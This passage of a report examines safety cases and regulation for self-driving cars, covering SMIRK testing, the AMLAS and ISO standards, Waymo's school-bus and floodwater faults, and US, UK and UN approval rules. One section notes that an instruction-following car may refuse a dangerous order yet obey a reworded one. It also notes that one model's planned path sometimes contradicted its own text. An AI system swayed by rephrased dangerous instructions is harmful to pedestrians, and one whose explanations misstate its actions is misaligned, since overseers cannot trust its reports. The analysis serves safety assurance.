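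SMIRK began braking in all 50 staged encounters, but in two of the 25 basic ones it still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 to 20 metres away. By the earlier formula, n = 3.0 / λ, 50 encounters without a failure to brake show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen in fewer than 6% of encounters.

### What the standards require

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. It is one of four documents that developers of learned components for cars are likely to use.

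AMLAS has six stages. Developers decide what the learned component must do for the wider system, write safety requirements for it, and choose and check the data. They then train the model, test it on data that did not influence its training, and test it again inside the complete system. AMLAS lists 34 documents and other items that developers should produce. It specifies the kind of evidence needed at each stage but lets developers set the performance limits.

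ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, and people independent of the development team must review the most critical work. Its software rules cover specification, design and testing, but they were written for code that engineers can read.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement for AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection onwards, analyse the causes of its errors and plan how to monitor it after release. They then have to combine the results in an argument that the component is safe.

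The standard UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product, including maintenance and the people who operate it. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Phil Koopman as its main author. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must either deal with each relevant item or explain why it doesn't apply. They must also choose measurements that would reveal a false safety claim once the product is in use.

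| Document | Main demand for a learned component | Numerical limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A controlled development process and a safety case | For random hardware failures only | How to trace a requirement to a network's weights |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data management and an argument specific to AI | None for the network's error rate | How much evidence is enough |
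| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole product, with independent assessment | None for crashes or test miles | How safe the product must be |
| AMLAS | Evidence from each stage of developing the model | None, apart from illustrative examples | Which limits to use and how to justify them |

Leaving out numerical limits is reasonable because a detector that only warns a driver can be allowed to miss more pedestrians than one in a driverless car, and a fixed limit could soon be too low for newer technology. But two developers could follow all four documents and choose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. An assessor who checks only whether each developer's documents are complete might accept both.

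### Cars that take instructions

A vision-language-action model creates hazards that SMIRK doesn't, because a passenger can tell the car to do something dangerous. Yu and colleagues, whose requirements for SimLingo were listed earlier, propose two reusable arguments for such cars, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it follows suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that ignored every instruction would never follow a dangerous one but would be useless.

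An ordinary hazard analysis lists what could go wrong. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen when a passenger gives a sensible instruction. For each manoeuvre, such as reversing or overtaking, the developer then looks for evidence that the car responds correctly whether or not the instruction is sensible.

A car can perform few manoeuvres, but passengers can phrase an instruction in countless ways. A car that rejects an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian might still follow one to "go back and see what that noise was". The chatbots in the robot study were similarly sensitive to wording. Test results for a list of instructions are therefore weak evidence unless the developer can explain why they should hold for other wordings.

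The evidence must also come from the car's movements. Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes planned a path that didn't match its text, so a written refusal wouldn't prove that a car had stayed still. Yu and colleagues built their example for a simulator where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, unlike real pedestrians.

### Keeping a case up to date

Traditional safety cases assume that a product stays the same after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on other companies' models, which may change without notice. Updates from a driverless car's own developer can also invalidate earlier safety evidence.

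Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to monitors on the machine. If a monitor detects that an assumption is false, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 95%, engineers reopen that claim. After an update, they sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety.

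So far the researchers have built only the part that works before release, and they applied it to the robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software rewrites part of the safety case when the results from one verification tool change. Engineers still have to link the results from the other tool by hand.

A hypothetical monitor for school bus violations shows what the full method could do. Suppose the safety case assumes no more than one violation per 10 million miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. On average, there should be at most 0.2 violations a week, and the chance of two or more in the same week is:

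P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%

Two violations in a week would be a good reason to reopen the claim. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations in 2025, so a monitor with this threshold would probably have raised an alarm early if the company had learned of the violations promptly. But a company that monitored 100 claims this way would get nearly two false alarms a week, and its engineers might start to ignore them.

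### Confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people working on the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left about 40% of the hazards open.

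Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have them search for ways the system could be dangerous. The discrepancy in SMIRK's limits may be a simple mistake, but people are more likely to miss a mistake when it produces the result they hoped for.

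Confidence in a safety case is also hard to measure. Suppose a case depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each. The probability that all ten are true depends on how the doubts overlap:

| Relationship between the possible errors | Probability that all ten claims are true |
|---|---|
| All the claims would be false for the same reason | 95% |
| The errors are independent | 60% |
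| No two claims can be false together | 50% |

The assessor rarely knows which row applies, and the 95% figure is also a judgement. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and advised against relying on them for approval without further validation.

This uncertainty matters for the conservative Bayesian calculation, where raising an assessor's initial confidence from 50% to 90% reduces the driving required by more than 200 million miles. A developer could get that reduction by persuading the assessor with a weak safety case.

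### How to test a safety case

Independent review is the most common response to confirmation bias, and UL 4600 requires it. But it failed with the Nimrod aircraft, where the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without properly checking BAE's work. Reviewers need full access to the evidence, enough time to examine it, and the power to withhold approval.

Publishing a system's requirements and test results lets more people look for mistakes. SMIRK's developers released both, so anyone can compare them. Companies have reasons not to publish such material. Borg and colleagues found that their industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability, even for software that runs only in a simulator.

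Another response is to record defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false, in the safety case itself. Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby recommend this in their Assurance 2.0 method. For every important claim, the developer lists the defeaters and explains how the evidence answers them. This makes it harder to ignore an awkward result and lets a reviewer check whether the answers are convincing, but only for doubts that somebody has thought of.

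Data from the road can reveal errors that neither developers nor reviewers foresaw. As with a simulator's predictions, this check works well for injury crashes but not yet for deaths. The quality of the safety case's argument and of its reviewers matters most for deaths.

### Waymo's safety case

In 2023, Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described how the company builds its safety case. Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company groups hazards by whether they arise from the design of the car and its systems, the way it drives, or the running of the service. It also assesses how credible the arguments and evidence are, and revises the case as its software and operations change.

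Waymo's recent incidents fall into more than one of these groups. Driving into floodwater was a fault in the car's driving behaviour, while the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was an error in running the service. A safety case limited to the neural networks would not have covered the remote worker's role.

The 2023 paper explains the method but doesn't present all the evidence for any particular version of the software, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether Waymo was right to release that version. Waymo says it assesses every version before release, but it released the August 2025 software to the fleet with the school bus fault. Either nobody had thought of that failure or the tests for it were too weak.

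An outside auditor could examine evidence that Waymo keeps confidential. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures can't establish that those procedures are strict enough. A more useful report would give the software version, the limits it had to meet, and the doubts that remained when the company released it. Waymo's crash record is still stronger evidence about injuries than an audit would be, because outsiders can check much of it themselves.

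### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a driverless car before it enters service, and no federal standard sets how well its software must drive. Some states, including California, have their own permit systems.

Most federal control comes after release. Companies must report crashes, NHTSA can open investigations, and a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days. The manufacturer must then repair the vehicles free of charge, which for a driverless car may require only new software. Waymo's recalls over its cars' behavior around school buses and floods followed this process.

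In October 2026, NHTSA gave a UN working group a list of possible chapters for a document on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, the list includes safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. The list places no duty on manufacturers.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires vehicles to be approved before release and supervised afterwards. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that a vehicle must first meet technical standards and then pass a separate test of whether it can drive itself safely and legally. Once it is on the road, the authorities can monitor its safety data and enforce the rules, and independent investigators can examine incidents. The transport secretary must also assess the fleet's performance every year.

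The government will base these decisions on a statement of safety principles, which it published in draft on 17 June 2026. The draft contains ten principles and sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. Two of the principles are relevant to problems with Waymo's crash comparison. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that a vehicle should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that protected its passengers but endangered pedestrians could therefore fail, even if total deaths fell. Comparisons with human drivers should also use data from similar places and be representative of Great Britain, so Waymo's record in Phoenix would not be enough for London, where the company is running trials.

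The principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and set no numerical targets. The technology trade association techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but says companies will need further guidance. Without it, two assessors could easily disagree about whether a car anticipates hazards well enough. The government also decided that explainability didn't need its own principle, so a developer may be able to get approval for a network whose decisions nobody can fully explain.

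The system is not yet complete. In October 2026, the government was still analysing responses to the draft principles, which also need Parliament's approval. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the target for full implementation. Passenger services have a separate permit scheme. Ministers put its regulations before Parliament on 23 April, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

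### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Its manufacturer needs an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators are credible, which many studies of simulated driving fail to do. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance, and the vehicles must record safety data.

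*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case, so a manufacturer must argue that its car poses no unreasonable risk, as well as present individual test results. The UN's guidance on what evidence to provide was still in draft in mid-2026, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That guidance could strongly influence how strict the rules are in practice.

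The UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the same requirements for driverless cars under two international agreements. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185, which is part of a 1958 agreement, accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is part of a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China supported the rules under the 1998 agreement, so an approval in Germany would not allow a manufacturer to sell the car in the United States.

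Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News said it would be in about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* in The Korea Herald cites a UN official who told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. On that timetable, Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026.

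### Approval before or after release

| | United States | Great Britain | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | The government approves and authorises the vehicle | An authority assesses the safety case and the manufacturer's safety management |
| After release | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Monitoring, enforcement and a yearly assessment | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
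| Required standard of driving | No general federal standard | A careful and competent human driver | At least a competent human driver |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Act passed, full system planned for 2027 | Adopted, expected to take effect in January 2027 |

Supporters of the American approach can point to Waymo, which has gathered strong evidence about injuries over 271.3 million driverless miles. The company could do this only because regulators let it operate without first requiring that evidence.

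The drawback is that the public takes part in the test. People in Phoenix and San Francisco shared the roads with driverless cars before anyone could measure how often the cars injured people, and most had no say in the decision. Prior approval at least requires someone outside the company to examine the reasons for thinking a car is safe. An authority could first allow a small fleet in a narrow domain and expand it as results came in, rather than wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

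Waymo's school bus fault arrived in a later software update, so approval of the original car would not have prevented it. An authority could review every update in depth, but that might delay urgent safety repairs. It could instead audit how the company decides whether an update is safe, and require a new approval only for major changes. But Waymo's own assessment missed the school bus fault, so regulators who rely on a company's process also need information from outside the company, such as school districts' records of cars passing their buses.
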